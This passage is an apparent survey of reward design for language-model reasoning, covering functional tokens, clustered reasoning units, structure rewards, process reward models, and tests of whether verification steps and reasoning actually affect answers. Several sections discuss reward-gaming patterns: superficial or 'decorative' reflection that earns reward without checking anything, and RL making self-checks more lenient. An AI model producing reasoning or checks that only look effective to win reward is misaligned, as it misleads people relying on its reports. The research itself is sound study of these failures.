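Reinforced functional token tuning (RFTT) also starts from a list that people wrote, but the model produces its own examples of how to use it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Reinforced Functional Token Tuning*, add eight new tokens to the model's vocabulary. These stand for clarifying the question, analysing it, posing a subquestion, taking the next step, answering directly, verifying, refining and giving the output.

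The examples come from Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores many continuations of a solution and returns more often to the promising ones. Each node in the tree is a partial solution. At each node, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

value / visits + c × √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits)

The first term favours branches that have gone well, the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between them. At the end of a branch, the search tries each function by giving the model a prompt for it, such as asking it to break the problem into parts.

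This search uses six of the eight functions, all except verification and refinement. Zhang, Yao and colleagues construct the verification passages afterwards, using a correct solution that a process reward model rates highly and a wrong solution that shares most of its steps. They show the model both solutions and ask where the wrong one fails. The training example contains the shared steps, the wrong steps, the explanation of the error and the correct steps, in that order, with markers around each.

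Every verification passage in these examples therefore follows a real mistake and was written by a model that could see the correct solution. The policy will later have to verify its work without seeing the solution, and often that work will contain no mistake.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy samples the markers itself to grow new trees. A correct final answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.1. Intermediate steps receive a process reward, which the user can switch off. The markers receive no reward, so they mainly serve to make the policy try different kinds of step. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 79.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 32.2% to 60.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains are for the complete method and don't show what the markers contributed. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) also report that the method generalizes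 beyond mathematics in a later version of the work, *Incentivizing LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Functional Monte Carlo Tree Search*.

Atom-Searcher does not use a closed list, but it is unclear how much of the resulting vocabulary comes from the policy itself. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on logic-puzzle solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, then tested it on olympiad mathematics, which the fine-tuning data did not include. Fine-tuning raised the average number of identifiable reasoning units per attempt from 2.8 to 19.6, and the number of checks from 0.1 to 4.0. On puzzles, the fine-tuned model's mix of units broadly matched DeepSeek Reasoner's.

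A teacher's way of dividing its reasoning thus spreads well beyond the tasks in its examples. Atom-Searcher's policy also began by imitating a larger model, so the units it later wrote probably came at least as much from that model's rollouts as from its own experience.

### Labels fitted to existing traces

Maniparambil and colleagues needed to count units in untagged reasoning. Their software splits each trace (the written record of a model's reasoning) into passages of 80 to 250 tokens, cutting at paragraph breaks and at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Case 1". Each passage gets one of nine labels, called reasoning primitives: plan, set up, enumerate, hypothesize, compute, check, backtrack, summarize or other.

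The researchers developed the nine definitions with two language models as a jury, revising them until both models gave the same label to 86% of a held-out set of passages. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the jury, which reached an average F1 of 0.80 against the jury's consensus. Real traces therefore shaped the definitions, though people and models still proposed the categories. The 86% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both jurors are DeepSeek models that may share the same habits, and the figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. It measures how consistently two similar models apply the definitions, not whether a passage does what its label says.

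Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, derive categories from a model's internal activations and name them afterwards. They record the activations while the model reasons and average them over each sentence. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each input with a few features from a limited set, to reconstruct these averages. Sparse autoencoders often have many thousands of features, but this one has between 5 and 50, so each feature has to cover a broad type of sentence. A language model then writes a title and description for each feature after reading 100 sentences that activate it most strongly and 100 random ones from the same cluster.

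Venhoff and colleagues chose the number of features by testing how well a language model could sort sentences using the feature descriptions, how confident it was and how little the categories overlapped. They settled on 5 to 15 categories, depending on the model. For one 7-billion-parameter model, they trained the autoencoder five times from different random starting points. On average, 93.3% of the features in one run had a close match in another, compared with around 30% for large autoencoders. Human labels matched 14 of that model's 15 category names.

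Of these methods, this one most plausibly found its units in the traces, because people chose only the unit of length, a sentence, and the range of sizes. However, the researchers built a separate taxonomy for each of the nine models they studied, so each result belongs to one model.

Venhoff and colleagues also looked at points where a base model and its reasoning-trained version would write different tokens, and pushed the base model's activations towards the category that the reasoning model was using. This recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the two versions when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning alone, but only about 11% when it had learned by imitating a teacher's reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas imitation teaches it new ones. Each group of models came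 from a different project, so other differences between the projects may contribute. Still, the result fits the puzzle experiment, and both suggest that units seeded with a teacher's examples are largely the teacher's.

Neither team uses its labels as a reward. The puzzle researchers add a bonus for correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to produce before reinforcement learning, but they don't use the nine labels to compute it.

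### Clusters without names

*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in removing people from the process, and it does train on the result. It splits a response into steps at formatting breaks. An embedding model turns each step into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for steps with similar content, and a standard clustering algorithm groups the steps. The researchers treat each group as a "latent reasoning function", such as calculation or verification, but the method doesn't name the groups.

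The groups then become the nodes of a graph. Whenever one step is followed by a step from a different group, the program draws a link between the two groups. The reward depends on the shape of this graph:

structure reward = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

C measures how tightly the groups are connected. It is the share of a group's pairs of neighbours that are also linked to each other, averaged over all groups with at least two neighbours. L is the average number of links on the shortest route between two groups. High C with low L is typical of small-world networks, and earlier studies had found that reasoning with this shape is more often correct.

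SARL replaces the outcome reward with one computed without checking the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on problems from past AIME contests. The model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.5% to 72.2%, compared with 71.7% using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The researchers also report an average gain of 30.4% on open-ended tasks such as writing and planning, where no program can check an answer.

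The mathematics result is weak evidence that the clusters capture reasoning functions, because two other methods that also train without correct answers came within about a point of SARL. One rewards agreement with the majority of rollouts (71.1%) and the other rewards low uncertainty (71.5%). A strong model seems to gain 6 or 7 points here from any of several quite different signals.

### One trace, cut twice

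The algebra problem from Lightman and colleagues, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, shows how much the units depend on the method used to define them. In the invented solution below, the policy makes a mistake, then identifies and corrects it. The third column shows labels assigned by hand from the nine primitives. The fourth shows the groups a clustering algorithm might produce if it sorted the steps by appearance, with algebraic expressions in group A, statements of a value in group B and numerical fractions in group C.

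| Step | Text | Primitive | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let x be the numerator, so the denominator is 3x − 7. | Set up | A |
| 2 | I will write x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and cross-multiply. | Plan | A |
| 3 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14. | Compute | A |
| 4 | So x = 7. | Compute | B |
| 5 | Test: 7/14 = 1/2, which is not 2/5. | Check | C |
| 6 | Go back to 5x = 6x − 14 and subtract 5x from both sides. | Backtrack | A |
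| 7 | So x = 14. | Compute | B |
| 8 | Test: 14/35 = 2/5. | Check | C |

With the clusters, the path is A, B, C, A, B, C. All three clusters link to each other, so the clustering coefficient C and the average path length L are both 1, and the structure reward is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the maximum. With the primitives, the same text gives five nodes. The set-up node links only to plan, plan also links to compute, and compute, check and backtrack form a triangle. C is then 0.58, L is 1.7 and the reward is 0.66.

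Suppose the policy had made no mistake and had written only steps 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. The graph becomes a simple chain, C falls to 0, and the reward drops to 0.43 with the clusters and 0.38 with the primitives. With either set of units, the formula gives a higher reward to the solution with the mistake, because going back creates a loop. It would also give full reward to a rollout that followed the same loop and ended on a wrong answer.

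The named units at least allow a different kind of reward. Step 5 is labeled as a check, so a scorer can reward it based on whether it found the error, which it did. No such criterion applies to group A, because it contains a definition, a plan, a calculation and a change of direction.

### What induction gains and loses

The table sets out who decides what in each method. Only the last two take their categories from the traces themselves.

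| Method | Source of the categories | What labels a rollout | Same meaning in every rollout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVMR | Researchers | The policy's own tags | Yes |
| TRACE | Researchers, after Toulmin and Flavell | A classifier | Yes, apart from classifier errors |
| RFTT | Researchers | The policy's own markers | Yes |
| Atom-Searcher | A larger model, from researchers' seeds | The policy's own tags | Only loosely |
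| Reasoning primitives | Researchers with a jury of models | A classifier | Yes, apart from classifier errors |
| Sentence clusters | An autoencoder, with names from a language model | The autoencoder | Within one model |
| SARL | Clustering of each response | The same clustering | No |

Inducing units from the data makes them fit the task better. A list written for one kind of task may suit another badly. Cheng, Li and colleagues found this when they moved from household chores to mathematics and had to write new checks, such as whether the response contains markers like "Step 1". Adding these checks to the outcome reward with equal weights raised accuracy on GSM8K by up to 3.9 points but lowered it on the harder MATH problems by up to 4.2 points. Clustering needs no new rules for a new subject, and it can pick up behaviour that nobody thought to list.

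Written lists also reflect opinions about good reasoning, and these opinions conflict. TRACE gives lower scores to sentences in which a model only monitors its own progress, on the view that hesitation signals confusion. Maniparambil and colleagues reach nearly the opposite view of hypothesizing and backtracking. On olympiad problems, ordinary reinforcement learning cut hypothesizing by 70% and backtracking by 80%. Their bonus for unusual solutions brought both back and raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 29% to 36%. A reward that discouraged every sign of doubt could remove behaviour that helps models solve hard problems.

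Inducing the units leaves a scorer or a person without stable labels for them. When one rollout has a unit called "reflection" and another has one called "risk analysis", GRPO compares average grades that cover different jobs. SARL avoids this problem by never grading a unit, but no one can check a unit either, because the third cluster in one response is unrelated to the third cluster in the next.

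Training makes this harder because the policy keeps changing. Venhoff and colleagues found the 93.3% match between autoencoders trained on the same traces from the same model. A policy that cuts its backtracking by 80% no longer produces traces like the ones the categories came from. Refitting the clusters would keep them close to current behaviour, but grades from before and after the refit would no longer be comparable. Freezing the clusters keeps the labels consistent, but they gradually become less accurate descriptions of what the policy does.

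A reasonable compromise would be to discover categories by clustering, have people correct the names, and freeze a classifier during a training run, with regular checks on fresh rollouts. The nine reasoning primitives come close to this design, but a jury of models replaces both the clustering and the human check.

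## Whether a step labelled verification verifies anything

A consistent label makes a unit easy to find and grade, but a verification passage can carry the right label and read like a competent check without affecting the answer. To have an effect, it must either lead the policy to replace a wrong result or confirm a right one with a check that would have exposed an error.

### Label, appearance and effect

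Suppose the policy is working on the algebra problem from Lightman and colleagues, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and has wrongly arrived at x = 7. It then writes this passage inside verification tags:

> Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7), and the right-hand side expands to 6x − 14. Both lines agree with the work above, so x = 7 is confirmed.

The passage reads like careful verification, but it only repeats two correct calculations that were never in doubt, and the policy could have written it after any value of x. Substituting 7 into the original fraction gives 1/2 instead of 2/5, which shows that 7 is wrong. Substituting the correct value, 14, confirms the answer without changing it, because 7 would have failed the same test.

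A string-matching rule can detect the label, and a reasoning reward model like Atom-Searcher's can judge how the passage reads. Finding out whether the passage had an effect takes an experiment, such as altering or removing it and running the model again.

### When checking raises accuracy

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, work out how good a check has to be. In their simplified account, the policy proposes a step, marks it right or wrong, and tries again if it marked the step wrong. Let μ be the probability that a proposed step is correct, e₋ the share of correct steps that the check rejects, and e₊ the share of wrong steps that it accepts. An accepted step is then correct with probability

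μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

This is higher than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ is less than 1. That is a weak condition, since any check that accepts correct steps more often than wrong ones meets it. If a policy gets 80% of its steps right, and a check rejects 10% of correct steps and accepts 40% of wrong ones, then accepted steps are correct 90% of the time. The chance of ten correct steps in a row rises from 11% to 35%. If the check rejected 60% of correct steps instead, the two error rates would add up to 1, and the policy would need an average of 2.5 attempts per accepted step with no gain in accuracy.

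The theorem assumes that retries are unlimited and that a rejected attempt gives no information about the next one. In practice, a rejection often means that the problem is hard for the policy, in which case the check has to be better than the theorem requires.

Yu, Xia and colleagues tested these ideas on transformers with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards raised accuracy on problems like those in training but barely changed it on harder ones. It did not improve the policy's check, which rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. The researchers explain that rejecting a correct step uses up one of a limited number of attempts, so the outcome reward favours a lenient check, and a small change in the network's output layer can produce one.

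When the policy could skip the check, reinforcement learning also made it check more often, provided that training sampled with extra randomness. A policy that writes more verification passages has therefore not necessarily become better at finding mistakes. It remains to be tested whether large language models trade one error for the other in the same way.

### How often a check changes the answer

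Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight reasoning models do after they first state an answer to a mathematics problem. They used another model to mark every answer in a rollout, then compared each answer with the next. Over 90% of the reflections between answers left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which also counts checks of intermediate results, reports that 85–95% of rechecks only confirm the earlier result.

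These percentages can make checks look worse than they are, because a check can only correct wrong answers. If 80% of first answers are right, even a perfect check will confirm 80% of them. A more useful figure is the share of wrong answers that the check catches.

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this for ten agents that solve tasks by running terminal commands. They identified the point in each rollout where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it. The figures are averages over the ten agents.

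| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.3% |
| Solutions passing the check that were correct | 51.5% |
| Correctly detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

Solutions that pass the check are correct only about half the time, mostly because the rates in the table imply that only about three in ten first solutions were correct. If 80% had been correct, about 90% of the solutions that passed the same check would have been correct. The check's own error rates, roughly 10% and 39%, are close to those in the worked example above and well within the theorem's condition. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the last, far more than in the mathematics study. One likely reason is that a command returns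 a result from outside the model, whereas a model rereading its own algebra may repeat its mistake.

Self-checking can also do harm. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models revised an answer whenever their own check rejected it. Stricter checks caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, and every strategy tested changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

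Checks of intermediate steps look more useful than checks of finished answers. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps in 1,260 traces depend on each other. Reasoning models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and final answers about 6 times. When an intermediate check led to an explicit correction, a model judged the original step correct in 64% of cases and its replacement correct in 84%. The corrections therefore seem to have helped overall, although most of the steps they replaced were already correct.

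The same maps show that 79.6% of wrong steps play no part in deriving the final answer, often because the model abandons that line of work. A reward that counts errors or corrections is therefore a poor measure of how they affect the answer.

Whether a change of strategy helps also depends on when it happens. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied over a million traces and found that spontaneous changes of strategy are rare and seldom improve accuracy, but that triggering one when the model was uncertain reliably helped.

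Reflection can also improve a model through training, even if individual reflections rarely change an answer. Kang and colleagues cut off correct solutions after the answer had been stated one to six times, then fine-tuned two models on them, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Training on the longest versions beat training on the shortest by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers. Yu, Xia and colleagues found that learning to verify could make small transformers more accurate even with verification switched off. Atom-Searcher's fine-tuning on labelled units could have helped in the same way, which is another reason to want a version trained without grades for the units.

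### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Even a correct check has no effect if the model doesn't use it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test for this by slightly altering the numbers in a step and measuring how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered, then average the sizes of the two changes. The second condition matters for verification because a check that agrees with the earlier steps may look unnecessary while they are intact, but can preserve the answer when they are altered.

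On the MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with around a trillion parameters, changed the probability by half a percentage point or less. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. One of their examples is a check that correctly repeats the algebra of a trigonometric simplification. In another, the check contains the right result, but the model follows the corrupted earlier steps and gives a wrong answer. The method changes only numbers, so it may miss steps that matter for other reasons, such as changing the plan.

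Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure the reasoning as a whole. To compute its causal importance (CIR), they cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to the answer it originally reached. With p_T as the probability after the full reasoning,

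CIR = average over all k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. If the probability of the original answer is 0.9 from start to finish, CIR is 0, because the reasoning didn't change it. If the probability stays at 0.2 for the first half of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.2 (using base-2 logarithms).

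Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning text alone points to an answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the reasoning with the answer deleted and answers twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. The test is lenient, since reasoning that skips steps can still pass. Reasoning can also have high SR but low CIR, as when a model writes a clear derivation after it has settled on its answer. Vague notes that the model relies on have the reverse pattern.

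They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model using outcome rewards alone. The main results are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, which suggests the model's answer was largely determined before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

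The researchers then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this version scored about 5 points higher than the model that reasoned. On tasks where at least one of them was high, the model that reasoned scored 18 points higher. Outcome rewards thus taught the model to use its reasoning on some tasks but not on others. These were small models on short tasks, many of which they could learn without reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence about long contest problems.

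### Rewarding how reflection looks

The simplest remedy is to reward reflection directly. *GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) adds a reward based on four behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards. The trained model solved 73.8% of a set of 500 MATH problems, 4.4 points more than a run without this reward. But another team did that run, so the difference may not be due to the reward alone. The reflection reward also rose steadily during training, which shows only that the policy produced more of what the reward measured.

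In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) try to separate useful reflection from what they call superficial reflection, which produces no meaningful revision or improvement. They first use self-critique fine-tuning (SCFT), in which a model criticizes its own solutions and learns from the critiques that lead to the correct answer. They then use reinforcement learning with effective reflection rewards (RLERR), which combines the outcome reward with a grade from 0 to 10 given by a strong model such as GPT-4o.

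The grader judges whether the reflection is truthful, constructive, specific and substantial, and whether it opens up new information. Truthfulness takes priority, so if the policy calls a correct step wrong or a wrong step correct, the grade cannot exceed 2. This rule applies directly to the confirmation of x = 7, but the grader must find the mistake without a reference answer. The rubric reserves grades of 6 to 8 for reflections that find and fix an error. It does not clearly assign a grade to a sound but ordinary check of a correct solution, so a policy might get a higher grade by making a mistake and correcting it.

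A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7% with SCFT and to 65.1% with RLERR. The evidence that the reflection grades caused the second gain is less clear. In an experiment with a smaller model on AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off at 42–44% when training used only the outcome reward or only the reflection reward, and peaked near 49% when it used both. In the final evaluation, however, the model trained with both rewards scored 44.2%.

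The researchers' effective reflection ratio also doesn't show whether a verification step verifies anything. It counts words such as "wait" and divides the number in correct responses by the number in all responses. If every response contained ten useless reflections, the ratio would equal the accuracy.

A correction test comes closer to measuring the effect of verification. The 7-billion-parameter model received another model's solutions to the 30 AIME 2024 problems, seven of them correct, and had to criticize and correct them. Before training, it corrected one wrong solution and made two correct ones wrong. After RLERR, it corrected nine and made one wrong. The improvement may not come from better error detection, because the trained model can solve about 63% of these problems unaided and may have ignored the faulty solutions and started again.

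### Rewarding measured effect

A more direct approach is to reward the measured effect. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Each addition generally raised both measures, tying the answers more closely to the reasoning, while accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. A policy could raise SR just by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gain remained in a stricter version of the test that removes paraphrases of the question. The added rewards did not reliably help where the base model scored near zero.

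Examples of good reasoning helped more on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. Fine-tuning on 64 traces from the stronger model o3-mini before reinforcement learning raised the final CIR on these tasks from about 0.05 to 0.4. With enough traces, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

TraceLift, which Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Correct Is Not Enough*, measures whether reasoning helps another model. A planner, which is the policy in training, writes the reasoning. A frozen executor, whose parameters never change, reads the problem and the reasoning and produces the answer or program. The reward is

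reward = 0.5 × outcome + 0.5 × quality × uplift

Quality is a score from 0 to 1, given by a reward model trained on 6,000 groups of sound and deliberately damaged reasoning. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, each estimated from three runs. Suppose the executor succeeds in one of three runs on its own and in all three with the planner's reasoning, which has a quality score of 0.9. The uplift is 0.67 and the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.8. If reasoning with the same quality score left the success rate at one in three, the second term would be zero.

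The table shows average accuracy in percent over four benchmarks in each subject. In the comparison runs, the planner trained only on whether the executor's result was correct.

| Model | Code, outcome only | Code, TraceLift | Mathematics, outcome only | Mathematics, TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 54.9 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.5 | 34.4 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

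TraceLift scores higher in every comparison, and for Qwen2.5-7B its reasoning was also shorter, so length does not explain the gain. The largest gain was Qwen2.5-7B's 4.5 points in mathematics, but about 40% of it comes from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems on which outcome-only training did unusually badly. When Han and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set, the gain in mathematics shrank to 1.8 points.

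The most informative test removed the uplift and added the quality score directly to the outcome reward. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 51.6% on code, slightly below the 52.3% from outcome-only training. In this setup, scoring how the reasoning reads did not help by itself, even with a reward model trained for the purpose. The score helped only when multiplied by the uplift, which is a measured effect. No version used the uplift without the quality score, so the score itself may add little.

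Uplift also doesn't fix some problems with the outcome reward. If the executor fails in every run, with and without the reasoning, the whole reward is 0, so a tied group of failures stays tied. If the executor always succeeds on its own, uplift cannot be positive, so good reasoning earns no extra credit.

Compute is a further limit. A group of 16 rollouts needs 51 executor runs (three for each rollout and three without reasoning), compared with 16 for the outcome alone. Three runs still give only a rough estimate, since the success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Yet five runs gave worse results on code than three (53.2% against 54.9%). Han and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths away useful differences, but the gap may also be variation between training runs, in which case gains of two points are less reliable than they look.

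The reward also depends on the executor. A weak executor may need every step spelled out, while a strong one may gain nothing from the same text. The experiments tested only an executor from the planner's model family. The mathematics gains persisted when the planner wrote the final answer itself, so the reasoning helped more than just the executor. An executor can also succeed because the reasoning gives it the answer. The quality rubric for code penalizes this, but the one for mathematics has no such criterion.

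Finally, uplift measures the reasoning as a whole, so an empty verification passage is rewarded along with a good plan. Measuring each unit separately would require deleting it and running the executor again. With five units in each of 16 rollouts and three runs per deletion, that would add 240 runs per question.

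## How a reward model scores reasoning steps, and how often it errs

Re-running an executor for every deleted unit takes too much compute for most training runs, so most methods have a model grade the reasoning. The grader may be a classifier, a general language model prompted to grade, or a model trained to reason about the steps before grading them. All three miss many faults, and they do worse on hard proofs and agent tasks than on the school and contest mathematics where researchers first tested them.

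### Three kinds of scorer

A classifier is the cheapest to run. Its developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs one number. They also put a marker after each step of the solution, and a single pass over the text then yields a score between 0 and 1 at every marker. Liu and colleagues give the usual training loss:

loss = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

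Here rᵢ is the score for step i, and yᵢ is its label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. For a wrong step, a score of 0.6 adds 0.9 to the loss and a score of 0.9 adds 2.3, so more confident mistakes increase the loss more.

Labeling reasoning steps takes a lot of expert time. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematical experts mark 1,860 steps in model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. This took more than 500 hours including reviews, or about 16 minutes per step.

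Monte Carlo labelling needs no human annotators. The policy continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach a correct answer. With eight continuations per step, labelling a set as large as Lightman and colleagues' 800,000 steps would take 6.4 million continuations. The label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer rather than whether the step is correct, so a wrong step gets a high label if the policy usually recovers from it.

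A language model can also supply the labels. Pan and colleagues note that this reduces the cost but introduces the model's biases, such as a preference for its own writing and sensitivity to the order of the candidates. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on pseudo-labels instead of real step annotations was very poor at locating errors.

A prompted judge needs neither labels nor training. Its prompt contains the criteria and a scale, and the model writes an assessment that ends in a grade, as in Atom-Searcher. But it adds compute to each policy update. With 512 rollouts per update and a 500-token assessment of each, the judge writes 256,000 tokens. Prompted judges also tend to miss errors. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a scorer that learns from a language model's own evaluations, without human labels, and beats the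 prompted judge by 8 to 14 points on a standard error-finding benchmark.

A reasoning judge is trained specifically for the task, usually in two stages. It first learns to imitate a stronger model's assessments, and reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match known labels. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to check whether each step fits the earlier steps, is used in later ones, is correct in itself, and helps solve the original problem.

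In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a judge to compare two responses in two turns. In the first turn, it picks a few of nine criteria and notes possible faults. In the second, it rereads the responses with those faults in mind. They designed this to counter "judgment diffusion", in which a judge that considers every criterion at once examines none of them closely. Atom-Searcher's judge seems vulnerable to this, because it writes a rubric for every kind of unit and grades them all in one response. The reward in *Think Twice* is 0 for the right verdict, −10 for the wrong one and −100 for malformed output, regardless of whether the judge's criticism is sound.

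### From step scores to one number

Suppose the policy solves x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 in five steps and makes one fatal error:

1. Let x be the numerator, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. 5x = 6x − 7.
5. x = 7.

Step 4 should end in 14, and step 5 follows correctly from the mistake. The table compares invented scores for this solution with scores for a correct but clumsy one, in which every step scores 0.75. The last row splits the correct solution into ten steps.

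| Solution | Step scores | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal error in step 4 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Correct, five steps | 0.75 each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Correct, ten steps | 0.75 each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The average ranks the wrong solution first. The minimum and the product both rank it last, but the product penalizes length so heavily that the ten-step solution scores almost as low as the wrong one.

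Padding a solution with harmless steps also raises its average score. Five more steps at 0.95 would lift the wrong solution's average from 0.76 to 0.86, while its minimum would stay at 0.05. The minimum, however, is vulnerable to false alarms. If a scorer wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently, a correct solution with 20 steps has a 64% chance of at least one flag.

The best rule for combining step scores depends on what the training labels mean. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that using only the last step's score works poorly for scorers trained on human labels but much better for those trained on automatic ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that a human label concerns one step, so multiplying the scores or taking the lowest makes sense, whereas a Monte Carlo score already predicts the final result, and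 the last prediction takes the whole solution into account. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found the last score to be the best choice for scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that averaging the step scores worked slightly better than taking the minimum, but used the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. These experiments all involve picking the best of several finished solutions. For training, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) tried the average, product, maximum and minimum as rewards, and *Stop Summation* later built its method on the minimum. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, averages the step scores so that longer rollouts earn no extra reward.

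The argument for using the minimum score is weaker for functional units, because a search agent can recover from a poor plan and an abandoned hypothesis may do no harm. An average suits such reasoning better, but it lets a high score for the plan offset a low score for an empty verification.

### Agent-RRM, a trained judge

Fan, Feng and colleagues trained the reward model Agent-RRM (January 2026) for their web agents. They collected rollouts from models ranging from 7-billion-parameter agents to DeepSeek-V3.1 to cover many kinds of mistake. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B then wrote an analysis, a short critique and a score from 0 to 1 for each rollout. Its instructions list faults such as needless or missing tool calls, unverified guesses and invented tool results.

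Qwen3-8B was trained first to imitate such judgments and then with GRPO. The resulting judge grades a rollout without seeing the correct answer. Fan, Feng and colleagues say the GRPO stage makes the scores well calibrated, but they report no test of the judge's accuracy or calibration.

The agent's reward is

reward = answer reward + 0.3 × Agent-RRM score

If the answer reward is 1 or 0, a wrong answer with flawless reasoning earns 0.3 and a right answer with the worst possible reasoning earns 1, so the reasoning score can never lift a wrong answer above a right one. On the two benchmarks where the researchers varied the weight on that score, results were level between 0.2 and 0.4 and slightly lower at 0.5.

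Another version of the agent also uses the critiques. It makes eight attempts at a question, then retries each one with a critique of that attempt in view. GRPO computes advantages over all 16 attempts together. In the final tests, the agent works without critiques. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle | Average of 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
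| Without Agent-RRM | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 52.3 |
| With its score | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 72.8 | 55.9 |
| With score and critiques | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 76.8 | 58.1 |

On GAIA, the best-known of these benchmarks, the critiques account for 70% of the gain. The three agents solve 35, 38 and 45 of the 103 tasks, so the score adds three solved tasks and the critiques add seven. On WebWalkerQA, the gain is much smaller and the critiques account for only a third of it. Over all 12 benchmarks, they account for about 38% of the gain. The GAIA figures are imprecise, since a result near 40% on 103 tasks has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

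Even that share may overstate the critiques' contribution, because the version with critiques trains on twice as many attempts per question, half of them revisions of earlier ones. A fair control would let the agent try again after simply being asked to reconsider, but Fan, Feng and colleagues did not run one.

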